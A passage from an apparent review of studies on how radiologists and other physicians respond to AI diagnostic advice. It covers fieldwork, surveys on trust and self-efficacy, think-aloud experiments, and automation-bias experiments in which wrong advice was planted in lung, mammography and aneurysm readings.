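The German case study compared radiologists who all used the same program, and attributed their differences to self-efficacy. A larger American study, *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022), compared three departments that used three different programs, and found that radiologists in the same department tended to respond alike. The researchers began ten months of fieldwork in January 2019 at a large teaching hospital they call Urbanside. They studied 40 radiologists, observed them for more than 500 hours, took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews.

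One department looked for lung cancer on CT scans, another for breast cancer on mammograms, and the third estimated children's bone age from X-rays of the hand. All three AI tools used neural networks and gave no reasons for their output. The radiologists formed their own view before looking at the AI result, which differed from theirs in most of the observed cases.

Disagreement was so common partly because even small differences counted. The lung and breast tools usually differed from the radiologists by marking extra spots on the image, and one extra mark counted as a disagreement. The bone-age tool gave an age in years and months, while the radiologists worked in whole years.

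### Interrogating an output

When the software's output contradicted their reading, radiologists in all three departments became less certain, because they could not find out why it had produced that answer. A breast radiologist could not see why it had marked some specks of calcium and not others that looked identical to her. Only the chest radiologists regularly took the output into account in their final diagnosis. They did so by relating it to their own judgment, using methods that Lebovitz and colleagues call AI interrogation practices.

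This meant examining the scan again where the software had marked it. The radiologist zoomed in, scrolled back and forth through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and checked older scans to see whether the spot had grown. They used the same techniques to search for nodules without AI. Scrolling helps distinguish a nodule, which ends abruptly, from a blood vessel, which continues from slice to slice. These checks let the radiologist judge whether the software was right about that spot, though they didn't reveal how it worked.

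The tool marked three spots that one chest radiologist had not identified as nodules. He checked each one, added two to his diagnosis and rejected the third. Chest radiologists felt more confident in a diagnosis after examining a mark and rejecting it. When a technical fault kept the output from loading, one of them set the case aside, phoned the technician and reluctantly finished the report without the output.

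The breast radiologists usually glanced at a mark from the software and dismissed it as a false positive. They read more than 100 patients' images a day, at under three minutes each, so one extra minute per patient would have added over an hour and a half to the day. They gave equally little weight to the absence of a mark. One said she could not skip a biopsy of a suspicious area just because the software had classified it as normal.

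The paediatric radiologists had more time to think about a disagreement with the software but little evidence to check it against. One judged a boy's bone age to be between eight and nine before seeing that the software put it close to ten. She compared the X-ray with the same textbook pictures again, learned nothing new and kept her estimate.

| Task | Uncertainty before seeing the output | Material for checking the output | Usual response to disagreement |
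|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | High | Many CT slices, adjustable contrast, older scans | Examine the marked spot, then accept or overrule |
| Breast cancer | High | Mammograms, older images and patient records, but very little time | Glance and dismiss |
| Bone age | Lower | One X-ray and a set of standard pictures | Look again and keep the estimate |

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that three things encourage radiologists to interrogate an output: a tool that can reduce their uncertainty, enough time, and other images rich enough to check the output against. This is plausible, but three departments are too few to show which of these matters most. The tools may also have differed in how often they were right on the hospital's own patients. Nobody compared the diagnoses with the truth, so the two nodules that the chest radiologist added may have been real or false alarms.

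### What Urbanside implies for self-efficacy

Lebovitz and colleagues did not measure self-efficacy, but two of their observations bear on it. The breast radiologists worried about missing faint cancers and were often unsure whether an abnormality was malignant, yet they dismissed the software's marks. If doubt were enough to make a radiologist study a second opinion closely, they would have done so, as their colleagues in the chest department did. But their doubts were about individual diagnoses, so they are stronger evidence against an explanation based on diagnostic confidence than against one based on self-efficacy.

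Senior and junior radiologists at Urbanside also used the tools in similar ways, whereas some senior physicians at the German hospital left the software to their juniors. The difference may come from who took part. The Urbanside participants were all licensed doctors or senior fellows with job offers from the hospital, while the German interviewees included assistant physicians. If self-efficacy rises mainly during training, Urbanside's radiologists may have had levels too similar for the study to detect an effect.

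### What radiologists say they want

When radiologists explain their trust in AI, they talk mostly about the software and their working conditions. Chupetlovska and colleagues interviewed 18 radiologists. All of them named speed as a key factor in whether they would use a system, and 17 named accuracy and reliability as key to trusting it. Sixteen were influenced by who had developed it, and generally preferred universities and hospitals to private companies. Thirteen mentioned ease of use and 12 how well it fitted into their workflow. Ten said colleagues' opinions affected their trust, especially good experiences reported by people they knew or respected.

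Self-efficacy is not among the themes of these interviews. The questions about the radiologists themselves covered topics such as experience, attitudes and expectations, and few people would volunteer that they consult a program because they doubt their own ability. Counting mentions also does not show why one person uses AI more than another. All 18 care about speed, so this concern cannot explain differences in how much they use AI, though it may explain why all of them would avoid a slow program.

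Seven of the 18 raised the danger of becoming dependent on AI, mostly as something that might happen in future. They thought people might rely on it too much when reading normal scans or when short of time. One instead expected that trying to catch the software's mistakes would make them more alert.

### A haemorrhage detector in routine use

In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026), Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian analysed 65 anonymous survey responses from a national network of American teleradiologists, who read scans remotely. The respondents already worked with the tool, which marks suspected bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. The article does not report how many radiologists received the survey, so the response rate is unknown, and people annoyed by the tool may have been more likely to answer.

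False alarms were the main complaint. Only 12 of the 65 respondents agreed that they were rare enough to be acceptable, and 22 agreed that the extra time spent on them outweighed the benefits. Seven said the tool had shortened their reading time, but 23 thought it made them less likely to overlook a subtle haemorrhage on a busy shift. Some comments described output that arrived late or not at all. Thirty-two respondents agreed that the tool fitted smoothly into their workflow, but only 19 would recommend keeping it.

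Thirty-three radiologists said they trusted the output when it agreed with their reading, but only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. The survey did not ask what they did after a disagreement. A radiologist may expect the software to be wrong and still look at the scan again.

An invented example shows why this would make sense. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a haemorrhage, and a radiologist misses two of them but correctly clears all 950 healthy patients. If the software flags both missed haemorrhages and 48 of the healthy patients, 50 flags contradict the radiologist's reading and 48 of them are wrong. The radiologist is right not to trust the software in these conflicts, but would find the two missed haemorrhages by checking all 50.

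Two other survey questions came closest to measuring behaviour. Four people agreed that they examined a scan less thoroughly when the software had labelled it negative. Twenty agreed that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions, ten times as many as reported trusting the software in a conflict. Radiologists can evidently doubt their decisions because of an output even when they do not trust it.

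Del Gaizo and colleagues also compared neuroradiologists, who specialise in the brain and nervous system, with the other respondents. Twelve of 23 neuroradiologists thought the time spent on false alarms outweighed the benefits, compared with 10 of the 42 others. This would fit with specialists needing the software less, whether because of skill or self-belief. But the two groups did not differ reliably on any other question, including those about trust and second-guessing.

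### An earlier survey in Sweden

The American respondents appear to trust AI much less than those in an earlier Swedish survey, but the questions were different. *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening* (Högberg, Larsson and Lång, 2024) reports breast radiologists' answers from late 2021. Of the 105 members of the Swedish society for breast imaging, 47 replied (44.8 per cent). Twenty-five said they would trust AI assessments to a high or somewhat high degree, 18 were uncertain, and four had little trust.

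Twenty-two of the 47 respondents had never used AI at work, which means many were predicting their reaction to unfamiliar software. The survey did not define trust and had no question about disagreement. Several people commented that their answer would depend on the system, and one trusted AI on easy cases but much less on breast tissue that was hard to assess. The two surveys therefore do not show that trust collapsed between 2021 and 2026. Radiologists may well have always had mixed feelings about AI in general and little trust in outputs that contradicted their readings.

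Högberg and colleagues came close to measuring self-efficacy when they asked participants whether they were competent enough to judge if an AI assessment was correct. Of the 47 participants, 31 believed they were, 13 were uncertain and three thought they were not. The question does not separate confidence in diagnosing from confidence in understanding the software, and the researchers do not report whether those who felt competent trusted AI more or less than the others.

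Respondents' trust had almost no correlation with their experience of AI (−0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1). But with so few respondents, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.34 to 0.25, so there could be a moderate relationship in either direction. The result for self-rated knowledge of AI was similarly inconclusive.

### Self-efficacy in using AI

*Artificial Intelligence Perceptions and Technostress in Staff Radiologists* (2025) measures self-efficacy, but as confidence in using AI. One of the four self-efficacy questions is whether respondents could complete a task using the AI with nobody there to tell them what to do.

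The 71 participants came from a single radiology programme in Palermo, and about three quarters were residents, doctors still training as radiologists. In September 2024 they filled in one online questionnaire about their view of AI, their acceptance of it (such as finding the software useful and intending to use it), their self-efficacy in using it and their technostress, which is strain caused by working with technology. None of the questions were about what participants did when an AI output confirmed or contradicted their reading.

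A favourable view of AI was more strongly linked to acceptance among people with low self-efficacy than among those with high self-efficacy, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Each one-point increase in favourability on the five-point scale went with acceptance 0.67 points higher in the low self-efficacy group and 0.35 points higher in the high self-efficacy group. This may be because people who feel able to use AI accept it even when they are not enthusiastic about it, while less confident people need to be persuaded of its value.

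The results for stress are harder to interpret. People who accepted AI more reported less technostress, but at the same level of acceptance, those with a more favourable view of AI reported more technostress. *Artificial Intelligence Perceptions and Technostress in Staff Radiologists* first predicts that a favourable view will be associated with less stress, but later says the prediction was for more stress and counts the result as partial support for it.

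This design cannot support a causal claim. The statistical model puts the view of AI first, acceptance second and stress third, but participants answered all the questions at about the same time. Stress from working with the software might equally have made them less willing to accept it, or a well-run introduction might have increased acceptance and reduced stress. Adjusting for age, sex and professional role does not settle the direction of cause. The answers also fitted the intended scales poorly, with one standard index of fit at 0.69, below the 0.90 that the researchers considered acceptable.

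### Rival explanations that depend on one another

Accuracy, time, workflow and colleagues' opinions are serious alternatives to self-efficacy as explanations, though some explain differences between departments better than differences between people. A tool that is slow or often wrong gives everyone a reason to ignore it. If its output arrives after the radiologist has finished the report, self-efficacy hardly matters. Self-efficacy might still explain why colleagues in the German hospital had different habits, even if time and image quality explain why Urbanside's chest and breast departments differed.

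A respected senior colleague's complaints about an AI program could influence individual trainees and may lead a whole department to dismiss it. Members of that department would then respond to the program similarly, regardless of their self-efficacy. A researcher who recorded only self-efficacy and usage would miss the senior colleague's influence.

Accuracy is harder to separate from self-efficacy, because radiologists often judge the software by their own readings. Suppose a radiologist and a program each answer a yes-or-no question correctly for about 950 of 1,000 patients, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree about 95 patients on average. A radiologist who assumes that they are always right will count all 95 as software errors, although the software made about 50. This radiologist might honestly tell an interviewer that poor accuracy was the problem, although overconfidence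 had nearly doubled their estimate of the error rate. Results from biopsies or later scans would correct the estimate, but radiologists do not get them for every patient.

### What people cannot report about themselves

Surveys and interviews record only what radiologists believe and are willing to say. Del Gaizo and colleagues warn that people may avoid admitting to lapses in vigilance, even anonymously, so the four who admitted examining AI-negative scans less thoroughly don't show how common this is. Others may do it without noticing, because a radiologist who stops searching a little early doesn't see what they missed.

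Radiologists also tend to see overreliance as a problem for someone else. The Swedish commenters attributed it to inexperienced colleagues, and the Dutch and Swiss interviewees mostly saw it as a future problem. They may be right, but people who already relied too heavily on AI might say the same.

Some answers also depend on how people understand the question. In the teleradiology survey, 28 respondents agreed that the tool rarely missed important haemorrhages, but only 21 agreed that it correctly identified most haemorrhages. A tool that rarely misses the important ones would normally find most of them. Perhaps some respondents read "correctly" as a reason to count false alarms against the tool, or let irritation with it influence their answer.

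Observation avoids some of these problems, although people may work more carefully when someone is watching. At Urbanside, radiologists in all three departments opened the AI results, so all of them could truthfully have said in a survey that they used the software. The researchers had to watch what happened next to discover that the breast and paediatric radiologists mostly ignored it. Hospital logs can cover far more cases than an observer can, but a log that recorded only whether radiologists opened the results would have made the three departments look the same.

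## Experiments in which physicians think aloud

In experiments that Jussupow and colleagues published in 2021, physicians reasoned aloud while diagnosing patients whose condition the researchers already knew. The researchers also chose when the software's advice would be wrong, so they could follow how a physician came to give up a correct diagnosis. Someone watching a radiologist overrule the software at a workstation cannot see the reasoning and usually doesn't know whether the decision was right.

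### The task and the advice

Participants had to decide whether a patient had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting lung disease that doctors usually diagnose with breathing tests. The researchers had built software that uses machine learning to predict the results of these tests from a CT scan. It displayed the scan, a table of predicted values such as lung volume and density, and a recommendation of "COPD" or "NO COPD". The researchers set the recommendation themselves, but no participant questioned whether it came from AI. An introductory video for participants described the advice as 90 per cent accurate.

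The main experiment had 47 novices. Twenty-six were medical students with about four years of training, and 21 were physicians with six to twelve months of clinical experience. Each diagnosed three real patients, two with COPD and one healthy, in random order. A radiologist and a lung specialist had picked these patients because their diagnoses were clear.

For the first patient, participants saw only the scan. For the other two, they saw the full screen, once with correct advice and once with wrong advice, again in random order. The scan and the predicted values always supported the correct diagnosis, so anyone who received wrong advice had evidence against it on the same screen.

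Participants took about two and a half minutes per patient, rated their confidence after each one, and gave a short interview at the end. Jussupow and colleagues chose novices partly because earlier research suggested that novices follow advice more readily, which would produce more errors to study. The participants' error rates are therefore likely to be higher than those of qualified radiologists.

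### What wrong advice did

| Trial | Participants | First assessment correct | Final diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47 | Not reported | 36 (76.6%) |
| Correct advice | 42 | 34 | 38 (90.5%) |
| Wrong advice | 44 | 36 | 24 (54.5%) |

The counts exclude participants who said they had not seen the advice, five in one trial and three in the other. The gap between correct and wrong advice and the drop from no advice to wrong advice are both too large to attribute to chance. The gain from correct advice is less certain (p < 0.10).

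Of the 44 people who received wrong advice, 36 began with the right diagnosis and only 24 ended with it, so at least 12 gave up a correct view. In the earlier formula, *k*, the share of correct assessments kept against wrong advice, is therefore at most 67 per cent. Among those who received correct advice, eight began with the wrong diagnosis and at least four of them switched, so *s* is at least 50 per cent. The novices changed their minds more readily than the experienced dermatologists whom Küper, Lodde and colleagues tested. This helped the novices when the advice was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

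Participants had some reason to follow the advice, because they had been misled about the software's accuracy. A participant who was right for 77 per cent of patients, and believed that the software was right for 90 per cent, should have expected the software to be right in about 73 per cent of disagreements, if its errors were unrelated to the participant's. But participants also had a scan and a table of values that contradicted the advice, and the experiment tested whether they would use them.

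Participants who reached the right diagnosis despite wrong advice had rated their own expertise almost exactly the same as those who did not (p = 0.98). This is the experiment's closest test of whether diagnostic self-efficacy protects against wrong advice, and it does not support the idea. The test is weak because all the participants were novices, and their opinions of their own ability may have varied little.

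Clinical experience may have helped slightly. Thirteen of the 20 novices with clinical experience were right despite wrong advice, compared with 11 of the 24 without it, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

### How accurate the advice would have to be

Half of the advice in the experiment was wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. The results can still give an estimate of how accurate advice has to be before it helps. Let *q* be the share of patients for whom the advice is right. If physicians responded as these novices did, their accuracy would be

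accuracy = 0.905*q* + 0.545(1 − *q*)

With advice, the physicians' accuracy would equal the 76.6 per cent they achieved without it if the advice were right for about 61 per cent of patients (*q* ≈ 0.61). On these figures, advice that is right more often than this helps on average, and less accurate advice does harm. If the advice were right 90 per cent of the time, accuracy would be about 87 per cent, as Jussupow and colleagues also calculate.

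Someone who always followed the advice would need it to be right for 77 per cent of patients to match their unaided accuracy. The novices' break-even point was lower because many of them rejected wrong advice.

The calculation assumes that people respond to wrong advice in the same way however often they receive it. That is probably untrue, because a user who noticed errors in four out of ten cases would soon stop believing the claim of 90 per cent.

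The trial without advice is also an imperfect baseline. It always came first, when participants had the least practice, and it did not include the predicted values, so some of the later improvement may have come from practice or from the values. If the baseline is instead the accuracy of the first assessments in the two trials with advice, which were right in 70 of 86 cases (81 per cent), the break-even point rises to about 75 per cent. The advice was already on the screen during those assessments and may have swayed some of them. But the share of correct first assessments was nearly the same whether the advice was right or wrong, so its overall influence at that stage was probably small.

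The small sample adds more uncertainty than the choice of baseline does. Assuming the three accuracy rates are independent, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the 61 per cent figure runs from about 20 to 100 per cent.

### Frames and metacognition

Jussupow and colleagues interpreted what participants said using the data/frame theory, which the psychologist Gary Klein and others developed from studies of people such as army officers, fire commanders and nurses. *FOCUS* (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007) defines sensemaking as fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data. A frame is an explanation or story that accounts for what a person has noticed. For example, dark areas in a lung scan might suggest COPD, and the physician would then look for other signs of it.

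One or two early pieces of information act as anchors that suggest a frame, which affects what the person looks for next and how they interpret it. When something doesn't fit, the person may question the frame, compare it with others, replace it, or preserve it by explaining away the conflicting information. AI advice can therefore enter a diagnosis either as an anchor for the first frame or as information that conflicts with an existing one.

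The theory describes what people can do with conflicting information but does not explain why one person looks further and another stops. To account for this difference, Jussupow and colleagues drew on metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Ackerman and Thompson (2017) compare it to a thermostat in *Meta-Reasoning*. Monitoring produces a sense of certainty or uncertainty, as a thermostat registers the temperature, and control starts or stops mental effort, as the thermostat switches the furnace on or off.

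One such signal is the feeling of rightness that comes with a first answer. In the experiments that Ackerman and Thompson review, people gave a quick answer, rated how right it felt and then could reconsider it. When the feeling was strong, they spent little time rethinking and rarely changed their minds. But the feeling depends on cues that may have little to do with accuracy, and answers that come to mind quickly tend to feel right even when they are wrong. A physician can therefore stop checking a wrong diagnosis because it came to mind easily.

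Jussupow and colleagues use "self-monitoring" for physicians' assessment of their own reasoning and "system-monitoring" for their assessment of the software's performance. In both, physicians can rely on a general belief ("I'm not an expert", "the system has learned this") or examine how they or the software might have reached a conclusion about the particular patient.

Ackerman and Thompson use "feeling of rightness" to mean how right a particular answer feels. Jussupow and colleagues also include a person's belief in their own ability to diagnose. That belief is close to diagnostic self-efficacy, whereas the feeling about a single answer is closer to diagnostic confidence. Because their analysis combines the two, it cannot show which of them made participants keep or change a diagnosis.

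### Five ways of handling the advice

From the transcripts, surveys and interviews, Jussupow and colleagues identified five patterns, three of which have two versions.

| Pattern | What the physician does | When the diagnosis is right |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation, data-based | Forms a view from the scan and values, and finds that the advice agrees | Usually |
| Confirmation, AI-based | Builds the first view on the advice | When the advice is right |
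| Belief conformity, ignoring the AI | Keeps own view without checking the data again | When the first view was right |
| Belief conformity, favouring the AI | Adopts the advice without checking the data again | When the advice is right |
| Self-justification | Rechecks only the data behind own view | When the first view was right |
| System-justification, supporting the AI | Looks for data that fit the advice | When the advice is right |
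| System-justification, explaining away | Looks for a reason why the software went wrong | When the first view was right |
| Active consideration | Tests both own view and the advice against the data | Usually |

Participant 20's third patient had COPD, but the advice was "NO COPD". She worked through four pieces of information and concluded that the patient probably had the disease. She then considered the advice and abandoned her diagnosis without finding anything wrong with it.

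From that point she stopped discussing the patient. She wondered whether she trusted the tool, how accurate it was and how accurate she was herself. She said she was not an expert on COPD and would ask one in a real clinic. Since she had to answer, she chose "NO COPD". In the interview she recalled wondering "who's right now, me or the tool?" and said she had considered the software more accurate because of the huge database behind it.

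Jussupow and colleagues call this a belief conflict, in which a physician's belief in their own ability competes with their belief in the software's. If one belief is much stronger, it determines the diagnosis. Participant 20 favoured the AI, while Participant 12 noted that the software recommended "NO COPD" but said he would still call it COPD. He gave no further reason, so whether he was right depended on his first assessment.

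*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) describes much the same conflict between self-confidence and confidence in the system, and cites recent work suggesting that self-confidence may matter more. This fits the theory that self-efficacy shapes reliance, but physicians cannot use it to determine which kind of confidence is justified for a particular patient.

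If neither belief dominates, the physician goes back to the data in what Jussupow and colleagues call a validation conflict. Participant 18 received the same wrong advice as Participant 20 about a patient with COPD. She deliberately formed her own view before looking at the advice, and she disagreed with it. She went through the scan again from top to bottom. She found the air pockets less obvious than in the previous patient, which supported the advice, but the lung still didn't look normal to her, and she kept her diagnosis of COPD.

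Physicians who go back to the data can still go wrong if they look only for support for one side. In self-justification, they repeat the reasoning that led to their first view and tend to overlook evidence for the advice. In system-justification, they concentrate on the software. Participant 11 saw signs of COPD, read the advice "NO COPD" and decided that the patient might just have emphysema, a form of lung damage that often accompanies COPD but can occur without it. This compromise fitted both the scan and the advice, but it was wrong and could have deprived a real patient of treatment.

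Participant 17 rejected wrong advice on the grounds that one value in the table had caused the software's error. Participant 22 suggested that the software might have displayed the scan incorrectly. Both explanations were false, since the values were consistent and the display had no fault. They led to the right diagnosis, but inventing explanations in this way would let a physician dismiss correct advice just as easily.

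Participant 11 also illustrates that the patterns describe decisions rather than types of people. With another patient, the same participant examined the scan and the values, diagnosed COPD, and felt surer because the advice agreed. The 14 radiologists at the German hospital described settled habits, but in this experiment one participant could respond differently within half an hour.

### Confidence in each pattern

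Participants were less confident when the AI disagreed with them than when it agreed, whether or not its advice was right. Those who favoured the AI had the lowest average confidence rating, 1.81, compared with 3.47 for data-based confirmation. Half of them said they would have liked to ask a human expert, which the experiment did not allow. In a hospital, some might have called a colleague and avoided the error.

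Confidence was less useful for judging how well participants had reasoned. Those who explained the advice away were more satisfied than those who actively considered it, and their average confidence was almost the same (3.34 versus 3.30). Participants can apparently find an invented reason for rejecting the software as convincing as a careful check.

### Showing the advice last

A further 21 novices had to form their own view from the scan and the predicted values before they saw the advice. Fewer of them based their first assessment on the advice, but many more ignored it when it disagreed with them. Asking physicians to commit to a view first may therefore protect them from anchoring but also make them slower to accept a correction.

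Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the main group in any of the three trials. This result, from only 21 people, does not rule out a difference that would matter in practice.

### What experienced radiologists did differently

Jussupow and colleagues also tested 12 radiologists with an average of about nine years of clinical experience. None of them based their initial view on the advice. They relied more than the novices on recognising patterns in the scan and considered more alternative diagnoses. They often ignored advice that contradicted them, even when it was right. When contradictory advice was wrong, they made more effort than the novices to re-examine the data.

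Their accuracy was still lower with wrong advice (67 per cent) than with correct advice or none (83 per cent in both cases). Some ended up supporting the AI by settling on a diagnosis that fitted both their own view and the advice, as Participant 11 had done. Considering many possible diagnoses may even have made such a compromise easier to find.

On these figures, the break-even formula implies that advice would have to be perfect to avoid doing harm on average. But if one more of the 12 had been right when given correct advice, the break-even point would fall from 100 to 67 per cent. The sample is too small to show whether such software helps experienced radiologists.

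It is also hard to tell how much of their behaviour came from experience, because eight of the 12 saw the advice last, and that order made novices ignore it more often too. Only four used the original screen, so the comparison with the main group mixes the effects of experience and order.

Experience can also make people more likely to question surprising information. In one experiment by Sieck and colleagues, army personnel and laypeople read about students in Kosovo who had stopped taking a bus after its military escort ended. Those with field experience were three to four times as likely as the rest to ask a question that could explain the change, such as who was deciding whether the students rode. The radiologists may have reacted differently because they saw the advice as a fact about the software, which they could dismiss, rather than one about the patient, which needed explaining.

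Newer studies suggest a clearer advantage for experience. Columbia DBMI's article *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong AI advice came with a convincing explanation. However, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading explanations made 111 novice medical students less accurate.

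### Three patients and spoken reasoning

The 2021 experiment randomised which patient came with wrong advice, so it gives good evidence that wrong advice can make novices abandon correct diagnoses. It gives much weaker evidence about individuals, because each participant received wrong advice only once. A person who resisted it may have had good judgement or may have found that patient easy. Participants also could not learn how often the software was wrong, as they might over months in a hospital.

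The clear-cut cases also favoured participants who went back to the data, because checking the scan and the values carefully will usually help when they always point to the correct diagnosis. Evidence in a hospital can be less conclusive, as it was for the bone-age X-rays at Urbanside. Active consideration also takes time, and Jussupow and colleagues acknowledge that it may not always be the most efficient approach for busy physicians.

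Thinking aloud records what people can put into words while they work, so it is better evidence than an interview months later. But experienced radiologists recognise much of what they see without describing it. A radiologist who rejects the software's advice in one sentence may have ignored it, or may have silently rechecked the scan and confirmed their view. The transcript would look the same in both cases, so the experiment may overstate how often experienced radiologists ignored the advice.

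Speaking may also change the reasoning. Participants in the bus experiment were slightly more confident after thinking aloud than before. The extra time to think might explain this just as well as the talking. Either way, their confidence may have been higher than it would be in a quick, silent reading.

The patterns are also limited as an explanation of accuracy because some are partly defined by the final diagnosis, which was included in the transcripts two researchers used to sort the decisions. A physician who favours the AI has by definition accepted its advice, so this pattern always leads to an error when the advice is wrong. To show that active consideration causes better diagnoses, researchers would have to train some physicians in it and compare them with others.

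A larger experiment could at least show whether people who judge their own diagnoses well also handle advice well. Jussupow's *Metacognitions in AI-augmented decision-making* describes one in which 117 medical students and doctors rated their confidence in 150 diagnoses from CT scans, with and without AI support. She expects participants whose confidence best separates their correct diagnoses from their mistakes when they work alone to perform better with AI and rely on it more selectively.

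## Experiments with deliberately wrong AI advice

Most physicians in the think-aloud experiments were novices, and each received wrong advice only once. Other researchers have given readers more wrong advice and compared people at different stages of their careers. None of the experiments described here measured diagnostic self-efficacy, and experience is the nearest substitute they offer.

### What a planted error can show

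Researchers begin with patients whose condition they know from a biopsy, later scans or the agreement of experts. They either write the AI's advice themselves and make some of it wrong, or pick scans on which real software made mistakes. If they write the advice, they can show the same scan to one reader with correct advice and to another with wrong advice, so the scan's difficulty doesn't affect the comparison. Real software's mistakes are more realistic, but they often occur on scans that people also find hard. To measure the effect of such a mistake, researchers have to compare how people read the same scan with and without AI.

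Experiments need to measure how accurately radiologists read scans without AI to separate the benefit of correct advice from the harm of wrong advice. Suppose radiologists are right about 75 per cent of scans on their own, 90 per cent with correct advice and 60 per cent with wrong advice. Correct advice then raises accuracy by 15 points and wrong advice lowers it by 15. Without the unaided readings, the experiment would show only the 30-point gap between correct and wrong advice, which could be all benefit, all harm or a mix of both.

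### Wrong categories on mammograms

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, takes its clearest experimental estimate of automation bias from a 2023 study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which runs from clearly normal to highly suspicious and guides what happens to the patient next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which built up the radiologists' trust in it, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

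| Readers | Correct with right suggestion | Correct with wrong suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell about 40 per cent less than that of inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong in more than half of cases. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the other two groups to accept a category that was too high, which can lead to unnecessary biopsies.

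As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the study did not include readings without AI. A simple model gives a rough idea of what they might have looked like. Suppose a reader adopts the suggestion for a share *f* of mammograms, whether or not it is right, and judges the rest independently with accuracy *a*. Then

accuracy with right suggestion = *f* + (1 − *f*)*a*

accuracy with wrong suggestion = (1 − *f*)*a*

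The difference between the two is *f*. On this model, inexperienced readers adopted the suggestion for about 60 per cent of mammograms and very experienced readers for about 37 per cent. Their own accuracy would have been about 49 and 72 per cent respectively. Experience would therefore have protected readers by making them both better at reading mammograms and less inclined to adopt the suggestion.

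In the model, the readers who were most easily misled also had the most to gain. With suggestions that were right for 28 of 40 mammograms, inexperienced readers' accuracy would have risen from 49 to about 62 per cent, while very experienced readers would have stayed at about 71 or 72. These figures are only illustrative, because real readers probably reject some suggestions that look wrong, and the model does not account for this.

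### Advice from a machine or a colleague

People also follow wrong advice from other people. To test whether labelling advice as AI-generated makes a difference, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine the same eight chest X-rays, with advice written by human experts. The researchers told about half the participants that the advice came from an AI system and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist. Each participant received wrong advice on two randomly chosen X-rays.

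Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when it was labeled as coming from AI, while the other physicians showed no reliable difference. The label did not affect the diagnostic accuracy of either group. Radiologists did about 40 percentage points better with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38 points better. The radiologists therefore did not rely less on advice labeled as AI, even when it was wrong, although they rated it lower.

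Radiologists also rated wrong advice 1.0 point lower than correct advice, compared with a difference of 0.4 points among the other physicians. Both groups were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their correct ones. Many participants evidently had some sense that something was wrong but did not act on it.

Gaube and colleagues emphasise how much individual radiologists differed. Twenty-eight per cent rejected both pieces of wrong advice, and 28 per cent were wrong both times. But two pieces of advice per person are too few to show that some radiologists are consistently more susceptible than others. If every radiologist had the same 50 per cent chance of resisting each wrong suggestion, about a quarter would have resisted both and about a quarter neither, which is close to the observed results.

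In a follow-up study, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 223 physicians only correct advice. They attributed it to either "CHEST-AI" or "Dr. S. Johnson", and described both as performing as well as experts. Participants did somewhat better overall with the AI label, but the difference was not significant within either professional group (3 points for radiologists and 4 for the others). Since the advice was always right, "accuracy" here meant agreeing with it, and a participant who accepted all of it without checking would have scored 100 per cent.

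This time the label did not affect quality ratings, but it did affect confidence. Radiologists were 0.32 points more confident on a seven-point scale when the correct advice seemed to come from AI, while the other physicians' confidence hardly changed. Gaube and colleagues suggest that radiologists may assume the software examines an image differently from a person, and so treat its agreement as extra confirmation. If so, software that makes the same mistakes as radiologists could be especially misleading when it confirms a reading.

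Comparing the two experiments suggests why radiologists rated AI lower in the first. When the advice was correct and the image had no marks, participants rated the AI 4.96 on average in the experiment with planted errors and 5.28 in the one without. The averages for the human adviser were 5.28 and 5.26. Seeing errors may therefore have lowered participants' opinion of the AI but not of the human adviser, as the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues would predict. But the two samples were recruited two years apart, so something else may explain the difference.

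### False alarms and missed findings since 2025

These early experiments mixed different kinds of error or inserted errors by hand. Two newer experiments used errors made by commercial software, and together they suggest that false alarms and missed findings mislead different people.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested how radiologists respond to false alarms. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in brain arteries) on 20 MRI scans. They read each scan once with AI software and once without it, at least four weeks apart. The software had wrongly marked a harmless feature, such as a loop in a blood vessel, on ten of the scans.

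Three of the readers were residents with a year or less of neuroradiology. They rated the harmless features as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with the false marks. With the marks, they also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of 9. The three board-certified neuroradiologists rated the features as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings in both conditions.

The residents also benefited the most. They found 69 per cent of the aneurysms without AI and all of them with it, while the experienced readers already found nearly all without it. Whether the residents were better off overall with the software depends on how one weighs missed aneurysms against unnecessary scans.

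Many of these readers assumed that the software had been tuned to miss very little and did not worry much about aneurysms it might have overlooked. The experiment could not show whether they were wrong, because every AI error in it was a false alarm. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) also included missed findings. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The software had missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14.

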